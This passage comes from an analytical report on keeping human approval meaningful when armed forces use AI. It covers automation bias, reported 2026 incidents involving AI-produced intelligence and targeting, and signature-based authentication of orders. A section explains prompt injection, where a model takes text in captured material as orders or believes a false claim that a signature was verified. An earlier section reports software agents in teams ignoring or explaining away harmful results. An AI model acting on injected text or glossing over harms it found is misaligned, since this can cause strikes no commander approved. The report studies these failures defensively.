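Transcripts suggested that the gap arose partly because agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and, if they found a harmful result, more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The connection was weaker for the news recommender.

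The most reliable remedy was for the manager to both write a safety specification for the whole project and put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work. Naming a safety lead without the specification helped less consistently.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were building software rather than judging whether a report was true. Even so, the reviewers could block an act, as a military approver could, and that power was not enough. An armed force that used several copies of one model as successive approvers would also face the problem of shared errors, in addition to any confusion about who was responsible.

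### Which measures helped?

In Skitka's crew experiment, telling some students that they must verify every instruction from the aid did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did showing half the students the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining automation bias and the specific mistakes it causes worked better. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce.

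A more specific prompt can have a much larger effect. ECRI, a patient safety organization, cites a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors. The nurses caught 15 percent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 percent with one that included verifying the patient's identifiers. For a strike, the equivalent might be "compare these coordinates with the latest radar report" instead of "verify the target". But a specific prompt only helps with the errors its writer thought of, and an enemy can look for others.

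The evidence for making people individually responsible is mixed. In Cymek's experiments, pairs regained their advantage when people expected personal feedback. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers told professional pilots they would be accountable for their performance, the pilots did not do significantly better. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have just been more careful. Recording who is responsible may not be enough unless someone later measures how well that person checked.

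Feedback requires knowing the right answer, which armed forces often learn late or never. They could plant false reports in exercises and record which approvers catch them. Planted errors might also keep approvers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. But approvers would need to know that no planted report could lead to a real strike, and test data would have to be kept out of live systems, which simulated attack data entered in November 1979.

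The best-supported change to the approval procedure is probably to have each approver examine the evidence and record a conclusion before hearing the other's view and, if possible, before seeing the AI's. The nurse trial suggests that experienced people benefit from checking independently, but it takes more time, and the Sydney hospital's records show how easily staff stop doing it while still providing the second signature.

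### Students, pilots and nurses as stand-ins for officers

Military approvers might do better than these participants. The students had little at stake, while an officer who approves a strike knows that people may die. Approvers may also have more time for each decision and fewer distractions than a copilot doing multiplication. Officers who handle nuclear weapons are screened and trained repeatedly, and each has a formal duty under the two-person rule to stop the other.

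Other differences make the military task harder. Skitka's students had instruments that were always right, and a nurse can compare a dose with a written order. An officer may have only a blurred image and an AI system's interpretation of it. The experiments also used frequent errors so that researchers could count them. An approver who sees one false report in a thousand has much less reason to expect the next false report, which an enemy may have designed to look convincing.

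Rank could also matter, because a lieutenant paired with a colonel may hesitate to object. In the student experiments, partners had equal status or were assigned roles at random. None of these experiments gave two officers the same report from a language model and required both to approve an attack.

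## What has happened when armed forces acted on AI-produced information?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with an AI chatbot. CNN made the story public in September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which is based on four unnamed people who said they knew about the episode. The Pentagon gave CNN no comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not answered questions when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

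### The Chinese ship

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence as CNN's sources described it:

1. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.
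3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it, and called off the operation.

The preparations were apparently well advanced. In the passages of the CNN story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air.

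One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim that it was false is hard to assess, because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the cargo posed any threat. The claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. Menon (2026) notes in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* that CNN also did not identify the chatbot, and that it is unclear whether it was a commercial product or one built for the government. The four sources may have learned some of what they knew from the same internal account, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

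The published accounts don't include the name of the officer who approved the interception or how many people had to agree. The report the approvers saw looked like any other intelligence report, and Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. One of the experts NTI interviewed had feared that polished AI-written briefings would have much the same effect. An officer reading about both public records and intercepted signals might also have thought that they independently pointed to the same cargo, although a single chatbot had interpreted both.

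Checking that the order to board was genuine would not have revealed the error. Officials found it by asking where the report came from, and a line at the top saying a chatbot had identified the cargo might have made them ask much sooner. It is unclear whether they also had separate information about the cargo. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that the CNN story does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Knowing a chatbot was involved would have given officials good reason to doubt the report but would not have proved the cargo harmless.

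We also don't know why they checked the report's origin. A rule may have required it before a boarding, in which case the same rule might catch the next false report. Or one officer may have happened to be suspicious, as Petrov was in 1983, and the next report might get through. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the US military and intelligence agencies, which makes it more plausible that the check was luck.

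Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be, but that would require the analyst or the approvers to have overlooked contrary evidence available to them, and nobody has reported what other information they had. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers were failing to question their data long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

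### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts at least 165 dead, including schoolchildren, teachers and parents. Other reports give totals from about 120 children to more than 170 people.

Much of the explanation is fairly well established, though it comes from press reports about an investigation that the military has not released in full. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that the investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. US forces were attacking an Iranian base next to the school, and the school building had once been part of that base. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence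 Agency.

The data on the Minab school was very outdated. The building had been walled off from the base and converted into a school by 2016, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, and recent satellite images clearly showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. These images were a separate source that could have exposed the error without a new sensor or a second AI model.

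The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that an analyst flagged the change at the building in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and has never been connected to at least two intelligence databases. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

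Here, too, it is unclear who approved what. US doctrine makes commanders responsible for deciding whether to strike a target and for distinguishing military from civilian objects. An optional procedure, called target vetting, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is not known whether anyone started this vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

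In July 2026, three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the Minab school strike.

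This is consistent with the story of the lost note, because people could learn from an alert that an entry is seven years old without learning that the building has become a school. But if CNN's sources are right, the software flagged a problem and people dismissed it, so the usual worry about automation bias doesn't fit this part of the case very well. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so.

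### Did AI cause the Minab strike?

American forces were using AI on a large scale that day. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also helps commanders choose which unit and weapon should attack a target. The version used in Iran included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and could list targets and rank them by importance.

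None of this proves that Maven selected the school. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed "human error in wartime". But Klare also writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the officials meant only that the error originated in the database, not the AI.

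AI could have contributed in several ways. Maven might have recommended the building as a target based on the old database entry. Officers might have chosen the building themselves and used Maven only to match it with a missile. Or AI might not have been used on this target at all, but might have sped up the whole campaign so much that officers had less time to check it. In each case the database was wrong before AI became involved, and a more accurate model working only from that entry would have made the same mistake.

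American targeting had trouble with old data well before this war. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Faster targeting makes such errors more dangerous because a force that attacks more sites each day will act on more outdated entries before anyone corrects them.

Combining information in one system saves time, but it can also remove discrepancies that reveal errors. Mismatched screens helped expose the false alarm of June 1980. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and could now go from identifying a target to attacking it in one. Whether the older targeting systems helped reveal errors in the same way depends on how many of them used the same database.

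### Changes to Maven

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US military had changed its AI targeting after Minab. Keating, citing that report, says Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

How much this helps depends on what the system consults. Maven will find the same wrong entry if it only rereads the official database, but it might find the contradiction if it can reach recent satellite images or the tool where the analyst left the 2019 note. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person. This would probably catch some schools and hospitals wrongly listed as targets, though it could not have corrected a mistake about a ship's cargo.

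Someone must also act on the result. If officials ignored the earlier alerts to save time, adding another may do little. A system that could not recommend a target until somebody entered a recent source would be harder to ignore. But it would also delay attacks on real military targets, and officers in a hurry might enter something just to get past it.

### How much time did reviewers have?

According to official descriptions, people decide whether to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a video briefing on March 11 that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare writes that human officers supposedly review every target before anyone issues a strike order. A person can make the final decision in this sense with very little time or information.

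Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They count 13,000 strikes over 38 days and cite a book on Project Maven for a capacity of 5,000 targets in a single day. If a trained person needed 30 minutes to compare a target with recent images and other records, that person could check 24 targets in a 12-hour shift without breaks.

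| Pace | Targets per day | Average time between targets | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 42 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | about 4 minutes | 14 |
| Capacity reported for Maven | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 208 |

The 30 minutes is only an assumption, and requiring two people to examine each target independently would double the last column. Still, these numbers do not rule out careful review. A large headquarters could presumably find 42 people for a day, though they might not all have the right training. Shanahan described targeting as a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts.

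Many of the targets were also fixed sites that analysts could have checked before the war. If planners had known all 1,000 targets a month ahead, two people could have given each one 30 minutes. The school had been in the database for years, so the pace of the first day does not fully explain why no one looked at a recent picture of it. Time pressure better explains mistakes about moving targets, or about sites that Maven proposed only after the fighting began.

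There is no public count of the people who reviewed targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that on May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers authorized for its most secret networks from one to eight, but did not expand its evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded.

Witnesses raised similar concerns at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, two days before CNN published its story about the ship. They said human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In the headline, "authenticate" means checking whether a target has been identified correctly. Authenticating an order is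 a separate task, which computers can do almost instantly. Finding out what a building is used for takes longer, and a faster planning system does not necessarily speed that up.

### Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza led to an earlier dispute over whether human review had become a formality. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. If that error rate is correct and reviewers approved nearly every target, up to one in ten approved targets would have been wrong.

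In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

Even if such a directive existed, analysts may not have followed it. The nurses in Sydney rarely checked independently, despite a detailed policy. But the magazine's account depends on what its sources said about their own work, and outsiders cannot check it against the army's records.

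### What the missing records could settle

The ship and Minab cases are strong evidence that having people with authority in the process does not ensure that anyone examines the facts. At Minab, several reviews of the same building failed to correct the database. The ship operation reportedly went ahead until somebody investigated the report itself. There is no sign in either case that a forged order or an unauthorized person was the problem, so stricter authentication would not have helped.

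The cases are much weaker evidence about how often human review fails, because journalists hear about disasters and near misses but rarely about a reviewer who removes a school from a target list. There are no public figures for how many bad targets reviewers in the Iran campaign rejected or missed. Their work was valuable if they rejected 1,000 and missed a handful, but approval may have been close to automatic if they rejected almost none out of more than 13,000 targets.

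The cases also cannot show whether a second approver would have helped, because the published accounts do not include how many people had to approve either operation, or which of them looked at anything beyond the report or the database entry. The full investigation file on Minab might show whether Maven recommended the school, whether anyone did the optional vetting, and who dismissed the alerts. By July 2026 critics were calling on the US government to release its findings.

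## How can a recipient tell a genuine order from a forged one?

In the ship and Minab cases, the orders apparently came from people entitled to give them, but an order can also come from an impostor. A familiar voice or face used to be decent evidence of who was giving an order, but AI has made both much easier to copy. The recipient therefore needs a check based on something the commander has and an impostor lacks.

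### Voices and faces

Impostors gave false orders long before AI. In October 1943 the Royal Air Force began broadcasting to German night-fighter pilots on their own frequencies, using German speakers who imitated the ground controllers and sent the pilots the wrong way. When the Germans switched to women controllers, the British put German-speaking women on the air. Voice cloning makes this kind of impersonation possible without fluent speakers or good mimics.

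On March 16, 2022, during Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website. It appeared to show President Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was poor, with a head that didn't fit the body. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky denied it the same day in a video of his own. In November 2023, another fake showed Ukraine's top general, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, urging soldiers to turn against the president and march on Kyiv. No unit is known to have obeyed either video.

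Both fakes were public, so the men they imitated could publicly deny them. A private call to a single officer is harder to counter, because the real commander may not know about it. In June 2025 someone imitated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio with AI-generated voice and text messages on the app Signal. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The attempts apparently failed.

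Listeners are not good at spotting cloned voices. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 listeners. One group heard clips in pairs and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the typical listener answered "same" 83 percent of the time. The figure was only 11 percent for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" to every pair.

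The other group heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was a real voice or an AI clone. They identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If officers judged voices this well and one call in 100 was fake, they would accept 39 percent of the fake orders and reject 33 percent of the genuine ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the calls they rejected would be fake.

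The listeners did not know the speakers, and most clips lasted only a few seconds. An officer who has worked with a commander for years might notice an odd phrase, though a noisy radio would hide some clues. But voice cloning has had two more years to improve. It was already cheap in January 2024, when a magician received $150 to make the fake recording of President Biden used in phone calls to New Hampshire voters. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an employee who follows phone instructions because the caller sounds like the boss, and argues that a forger can now fake the basis for this kind of trust.

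Military experience may not help much in spotting forgeries. *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (GovConWire, 2026) reports that even experienced war planners proved susceptible to deepfakes placed in realistic scenarios during a NATO experiment in late 2025. But this account comes from Reality Defender, which supplied the deepfakes and sells detection software, and it includes no error rates. The article also cites research from 2023 in which people made the opposite mistake and dismissed real footage of the war in Ukraine as fake. Troops who had learned to distrust every video might ignore a real order to withdraw.

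### Why not use detection software?

*Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (Barrington et al., 2023) describes two ways for software to identify a cloned voice. The company that makes the cloning tool can add a hidden watermark to everything the tool produces, or a detector can look for flaws common in synthetic speech. An enemy will choose a tool that adds no watermark, and if they have a copy of the detector, they can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection methods analyze recordings after the event, but an officer on a live call has to decide during the call.

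Even a very accurate forgery detector would raise mostly false alarms, because forged orders are presumably rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine orders, and one order in 10,000 is forged. It would flag about 100 genuine orders for every forgery it caught, and officers would soon learn to ignore it.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not show whether an officer should obey an order. A recording of the real commander ordering an attack in last month's exercise contains no synthetic speech, but it is not an order to attack today. A commander might also use synthetic speech to give a genuine order in an ally's language. A warning from the detector is a good reason to call the commander back on a known line, but the lack of a warning is not enough to justify firing.

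### Codes, signatures and replay

The simplest alternative is a secret both sides agreed on beforehand, like the sealed authenticators in a Minuteman crew's safe. A code word needs no equipment, but anyone who overhears it can repeat it, so each one should work only once. Code words also have to be short enough to use under stress. American weapons laboratories found passwords of more than twelve digits unusable in battlefield conditions, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*.

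A code word does not protect the rest of the message. An enemy who intercepts "attack the bridge, code word Falcon" and blocks the original can send "attack the hospital, code word Falcon". A message authentication code prevents this. The sender's device combines the whole order with a secret key to calculate a short tag, and the recipient's device repeats the calculation with the same key. If anyone has changed the text, the tags will not match. One common method uses 128-bit tags, which gives a random guess about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

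With a shared key, however, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If 50 units share a key, an enemy who captures one unit's equipment can send false orders to the other 49. A digital signature avoids this by using two related keys. The commander signs with a private key that nobody else has, and every unit checks the signature with a public key, which an enemy can't use to forge orders even after capturing it.

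Signatures and tags still don't show whether an order is new. An enemy could record a genuine order to open fire and transmit it again a week later, after a ceasefire. Armed forces can prevent this in several ways:

- **Counters.** Each order has a number, and the recipient rejects any number that is not higher than the last one accepted. This needs no clock, but a genuine order that arrives late and out of sequence also fails.
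- **Time limits.** Each order has an expiry time. The recipient needs a reliable clock, and an enemy who can interfere with the satellite signals that many devices use to set their clocks might make an expired order look current.
- **Challenge and response.** The recipient sends a random number, and the commander signs it together with the order. An old recording can't contain the new number. But the recipient has to transmit, which may reveal the position of a submarine or a hidden unit.

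### One order from signing to acceptance

Suppose a brigade commander wants an engineer company to destroy a bridge between 0600 and 0800 on May 12. A system using signatures, counters and time limits might handle the order like this:

1. The staff write the order in a fixed format, with separate fields for the sender, recipient, action, target coordinates, start time, expiry time and order number, in this case 418.
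2. The commander reads these fields on a small signing device with its own screen, compares the coordinates with the map, and enters a PIN.
3. The device calculates a short fingerprint of the whole order and signs it with the private key, which never leaves the device.
4. Headquarters sends the order and signature by radio. It could equally use a courier or an ally's network, because nobody along the way can alter the order without spoiling the signature.
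5. The company's device checks the signature with the commander's public key, which an officer delivered by hand before the operation. It also checks that headquarters has not canceled that key.
6. It consults a stored list of who may order what. A supply officer's signature might be perfectly genuine but would not authorize a demolition.
7. It confirms that the order is addressed to this company, that the last accepted number was 417 or lower, and that the order has not expired.
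8. It records 418 as used and displays the order. The company commander then decides how to carry it out.

If an enemy changes the coordinates, the check in step 5 fails. If the enemy resends the same order that evening or sends it to another company, step 7 stops it. A perfect imitation of the commander's voice would not help, since none of the checks involve the voice.

The company commander still doesn't know whether refugees are crossing the bridge. None of the eight steps, except perhaps the last, requires anyone to look.

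### Stolen keys and compromised terminals

An enemy who obtains the commander's private key can sign orders that pass every check. The key therefore needs much the same protection as a weapon. Someone must know where the signing device is, report a loss at once, and be able to destroy the key before the enemy captures it.

*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a precaution from nuclear test ban monitoring. Engineers designed earthquake sensors that would sign their data so that neither side could alter the readings. But a government caught testing a weapon could claim that an official had defected with the key and forged the evidence. The designers therefore had each sensor generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official held a copy. An officer's signing device can also generate its own key. This prevents anyone from copying the key during manufacture or delivery,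 but it doesn't prevent someone from stealing the device or threatening the officer.

A force can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing keys often. If keys last a day, a stolen one is useful for a day at most, but a unit that misses one day's delivery can't authenticate anything the next morning. If keys last a month, the unit can stay out of contact longer, but a thief can use a stolen key for up to a month. Headquarters can cancel a stolen key early by sending a notice, which the thief will presumably try to jam. This is the always/never dilemma again, and no single key lifetime suits both a headquarters and a submarine. A force can also split a key among several approvers so that stealing one person's share is not enough to forge an order.

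An enemy may not need the key. The Bybit hackers got valid signatures by altering what the signers saw, which is why the signing device in the bridge example has its own screen. Malware that controls the receiving company's terminal can likewise display "order verified" beside any text. A separate device that only checks and displays orders gives an attacker fewer ways in than a general-purpose computer that also handles email, maps and AI software.

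### Signing an order without understanding it

A valid signature is good evidence that someone used the commander's key. It is much weaker evidence that the commander understood the order.

When AI drafts orders, it widens the gap between what a commander has signed and what the commander has considered. Suppose a commander tells a planning system to "secure the river crossing by morning". The system produces 40 orders for different units, and the commander has ten minutes to review them, or 15 seconds each. Order 27 tells a battery to shell a building beside the crossing because the system has classified it as an observation post. The commander skims the list and signs all 40 at once. The battery receives a properly signed order, and its officers naturally assume that the commander has considered the building.

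The battery might have asked more questions if the order had not been signed. Authentication can therefore make a badly reviewed order more persuasive, much as the standard report format made the chatbot's claims about the Chinese ship look conventional.

An armed force could make careless signing harder. It could require a separate signature for each order that uses force, or have the commander enter the target and permitted weapons by hand instead of approving what the AI has filled in. It could also mark which fields the AI wrote, so that the recipient knows what to question. These measures take time, and nurses' experience with medicines suggests that busy people will find ways around some of them. A commander who has to type 40 sets of coordinates may simply copy them from the AI's draft.

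Signing fewer, simpler orders might help more. The commander could sign the broad limits of an operation, such as the area, the permitted kinds of target and the end time, and take the time to understand them. Subordinate officers would then examine and sign the individual attacks within those limits. This spreads the reading among more people, but everyone should understand that the top commander has not approved each attack.

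### Orders to an AI system

An AI recipient can mistake information for orders, a problem human officers mostly don't have. A language model receives both as text. Its developers train it to give some text more authority than other text, but the training is imperfect. If the model reads "all units withdraw immediately" in a captured enemy notebook, it may treat the sentence as an order, whereas a human officer would not. Security researchers call this problem prompt injection.

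A signature alone isn't enough to tell a genuine order from a forged one if the model checks the signature itself. The model might accept a false statement that the signature has already been verified, because that statement reaches it as text, like the order itself.

The usual engineering solution is to give orders a separate channel. Ordinary software outside the model checks each order's signature, counter and expiry time, then stores the limits set by the orders it accepts. The model can read whatever it needs and propose actions, but the outside software controls the weapon and blocks any action beyond those limits. Suppose a signed order permits a drone to attack vehicles in one valley until noon. A planted message might lead the model to propose an attack on a town in the next valley, but the software would block it because the town is outside the permitted area.

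The same arrangement also helps when AI systems pass orders to each other. If each system receives only a summary from the one above it, a mistake or planted instruction near the top can reach every system below. Attaching the original signed order to each task lets the software at every level check whether the task still falls within what the human commander signed.

A separate channel can't stop false information from misleading the model within the limits. A false report that a bus in the permitted valley is carrying soldiers could lead to an attack on the bus. Tighter limits reduce this danger, but someone then has to sign new orders more often. The outside software can check coordinates and times exactly, but deciding whether something is a "military vehicle" takes judgment, and the software may have to rely on another AI model for that.

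### Can AI defeat the authentication itself?

AI could help an attacker break into the computers that handle orders. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that OpenAI's latest models had both compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They did so without human help and without any weakness that the testers had deliberately planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI had reported the first success on a much easier network only that April.

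The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because the testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A military network may also have no connection to the internet. But the result makes it risky to trust an ordinary terminal on the grounds that only a skilled team could break into it. It also strengthens the case for using simple, separate devices to hold the keys and check the orders.

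An attacker might also break the mathematics behind the signatures, which would cause a common-mode failure across the whole force. The attacker could then send false orders to every unit that relies on the same method, whereas breaking into a terminal can deceive only the unit that uses it. Two officers who each checked a forged signature would both get the same wrong result.

This possibility became less remote in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature method that no working system yet depended on. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, outsiders can easily check such an attack by running the code on a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs messages.

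On December 2 the NSA, which protects US national security communications, and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and moving their own systems to new standards by the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule.

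The government has not named the affected systems, as Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. In Valsorda (2026), *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, a cryptography engineer makes an informed inference from the official advice that a very widely used family of methods, including common digital signatures, is probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any method as broken, and that the methods it wants removed were never approved for US national security systems. A military network that followed the rules should not depend on them. But the NSA's instruction to find and remove them suggests that some networks have not followed the rules.

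The replacements are "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says it remains confident in them after reviewing Anthropic's recent results, which included a theoretical attack on a related kind of mathematics. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences today but lowered the company's long-term confidence. Valsorda takes some comfort that the laboratories looked hard at the new standards and found nothing worse.

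A forged signature on an order is useful only while units still accept that kind of signature, so a force that replaces its signature method before an enemy can break it loses nothing. Secrets sent today are already at risk, because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. An executive order in June 2026 gave the most important federal systems until 2031 to change their signatures. The NSA wants operators of classified and military networks to speed up the change immediately.

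Equipment must be designed so that its cryptographic methods can be replaced quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to swap methods as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one method. Swapping is difficult for a missile or drone that has its signature check built into a chip and will stay in service for 30 years. The update process also needs strong protection, because an enemy who could install a new checking method could get forged orders accepted without breaking the old one.

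A force could require both a signature and a one-time authentication code, such as the code based on remainders described earlier, for the few orders that matter most. The one-time code would remain secure despite any advance in mathematics or computing, but couriers would have to deliver fresh secret keys to every unit and keep them safe. That is practical for a few submarines but probably not for 10,000 drones.

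### When communications are jammed

Cryptography can stop an enemy from forging orders, but the enemy can still keep genuine orders from reaching the unit by jamming the radio, cutting the cable or destroying the relay.

The main rule should be that silence never authorizes a new attack. Loss of contact is weak evidence that a war has started, because equipment also fails in peacetime. The best-known example of the danger is the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of contact with Moscow on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

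A unit that is barred from starting new attacks can still defend itself, try other channels and keep following its last authenticated order until that order expires. Commanders can also sign conditional orders in advance, such as "if you lose contact for six hours, withdraw to the second line". These are most useful for movement and defense. A conditional order to attack is much riskier, because an enemy who learns the condition may be able to cause it, and the commander who signed the order can't call the attack off.

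Orders to stop need their own rule. The fake Zelensky video was an order to stop, so a unit can't assume that obeying one without authentication is safe. A reasonable compromise is to let the unit act on an unverified order to stop only if it can easily undo the result. A battery that receives an unverified order to cancel a planned strike could hold fire for ten minutes while it tries to confirm the order, unless the delay would endanger friendly troops, but it should not hand over its guns on the same evidence. An enemy could abuse the pause by sending false cancellations all day, so the unit would also need a limit on how often it waits.

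Drones make the choice harder, because jamming is a major reason for giving them AI. A drone that must contact its operator before every attack can't attack while an enemy is jamming the link, but one that needs no contact can keep attacking after the operator has learned of a mistake. A compromise is to store a signed order on board that lets the drone attack certain targets in a certain area until a certain time, after which it must disarm and return or land. With a 20-minute limit, a canceled mission would continue for at most 20 minutes, but an enemy could end a valid mission by jamming the drone for longer than that.

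## How has shared approval worked in conventional operations?

The best-documented conventional case of shared approval is the "dual key" used in Bosnia from 1993 to 1995, which required both the United Nations (UN) and NATO to approve air attacks. Approval often took hours. In July 1995, air support came too late for the town of Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces went on to murder thousands of men and boys.

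### Who held the keys in Bosnia?

In Bosnia, the UN had lightly armed peacekeepers scattered among the warring sides, and NATO had aircraft overhead. On August 9, 1993, NATO's governing council decided that air strikes would require agreement from both the UN force commander and the head of NATO's southern command. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali also had to authorize the first use of air power, according to the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), an official account of how Srebrenica fell.

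The rules distinguished "close air support", which protected peacekeepers under attack, from "air strikes", which could hit distant targets for a wider purpose. For close air support, NATO had in effect already given its approval. Bucknam (2003), a US Air Force officer, explains in the history *Responsibility of Command* that NATO sent aircraft to the area while the request was still moving up the UN chain. Any of five senior NATO commanders could then clear the pilot to attack.

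The UN kept its key much higher up. At first only Boutros-Ghali, in New York, could approve an attack. General Francis Briquemont, who commanded the UN troops in Bosnia, said getting his approval took four to six hours at best. In February 1994 Boutros-Ghali allowed Yasushi Akashi, his special representative in the region, to approve close air support but not air strikes.

Two events that winter show how a second key could delay an attack. On February 28, 1994, NATO fighters caught Serb jets bombing a Bosnian town in violation of a no-fly zone. NATO didn't need UN approval to enforce the zone, and its pilots shot down four jets within about 15 minutes of detecting them. On March 12, French peacekeepers near Bihać came under fire and asked for help. American aircraft arrived within minutes, and a gunship later circled with the Serb gun in its sights. Akashi already had the authority to decide,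 but he consulted Boutros-Ghali and tried to telephone the Bosnian Serb leader. He approved the attack at about midnight, hours after the request. By then the gunship had left and come back, and the controllers on the ground could not confirm that its crew had found the right gun, so no aircraft fired.

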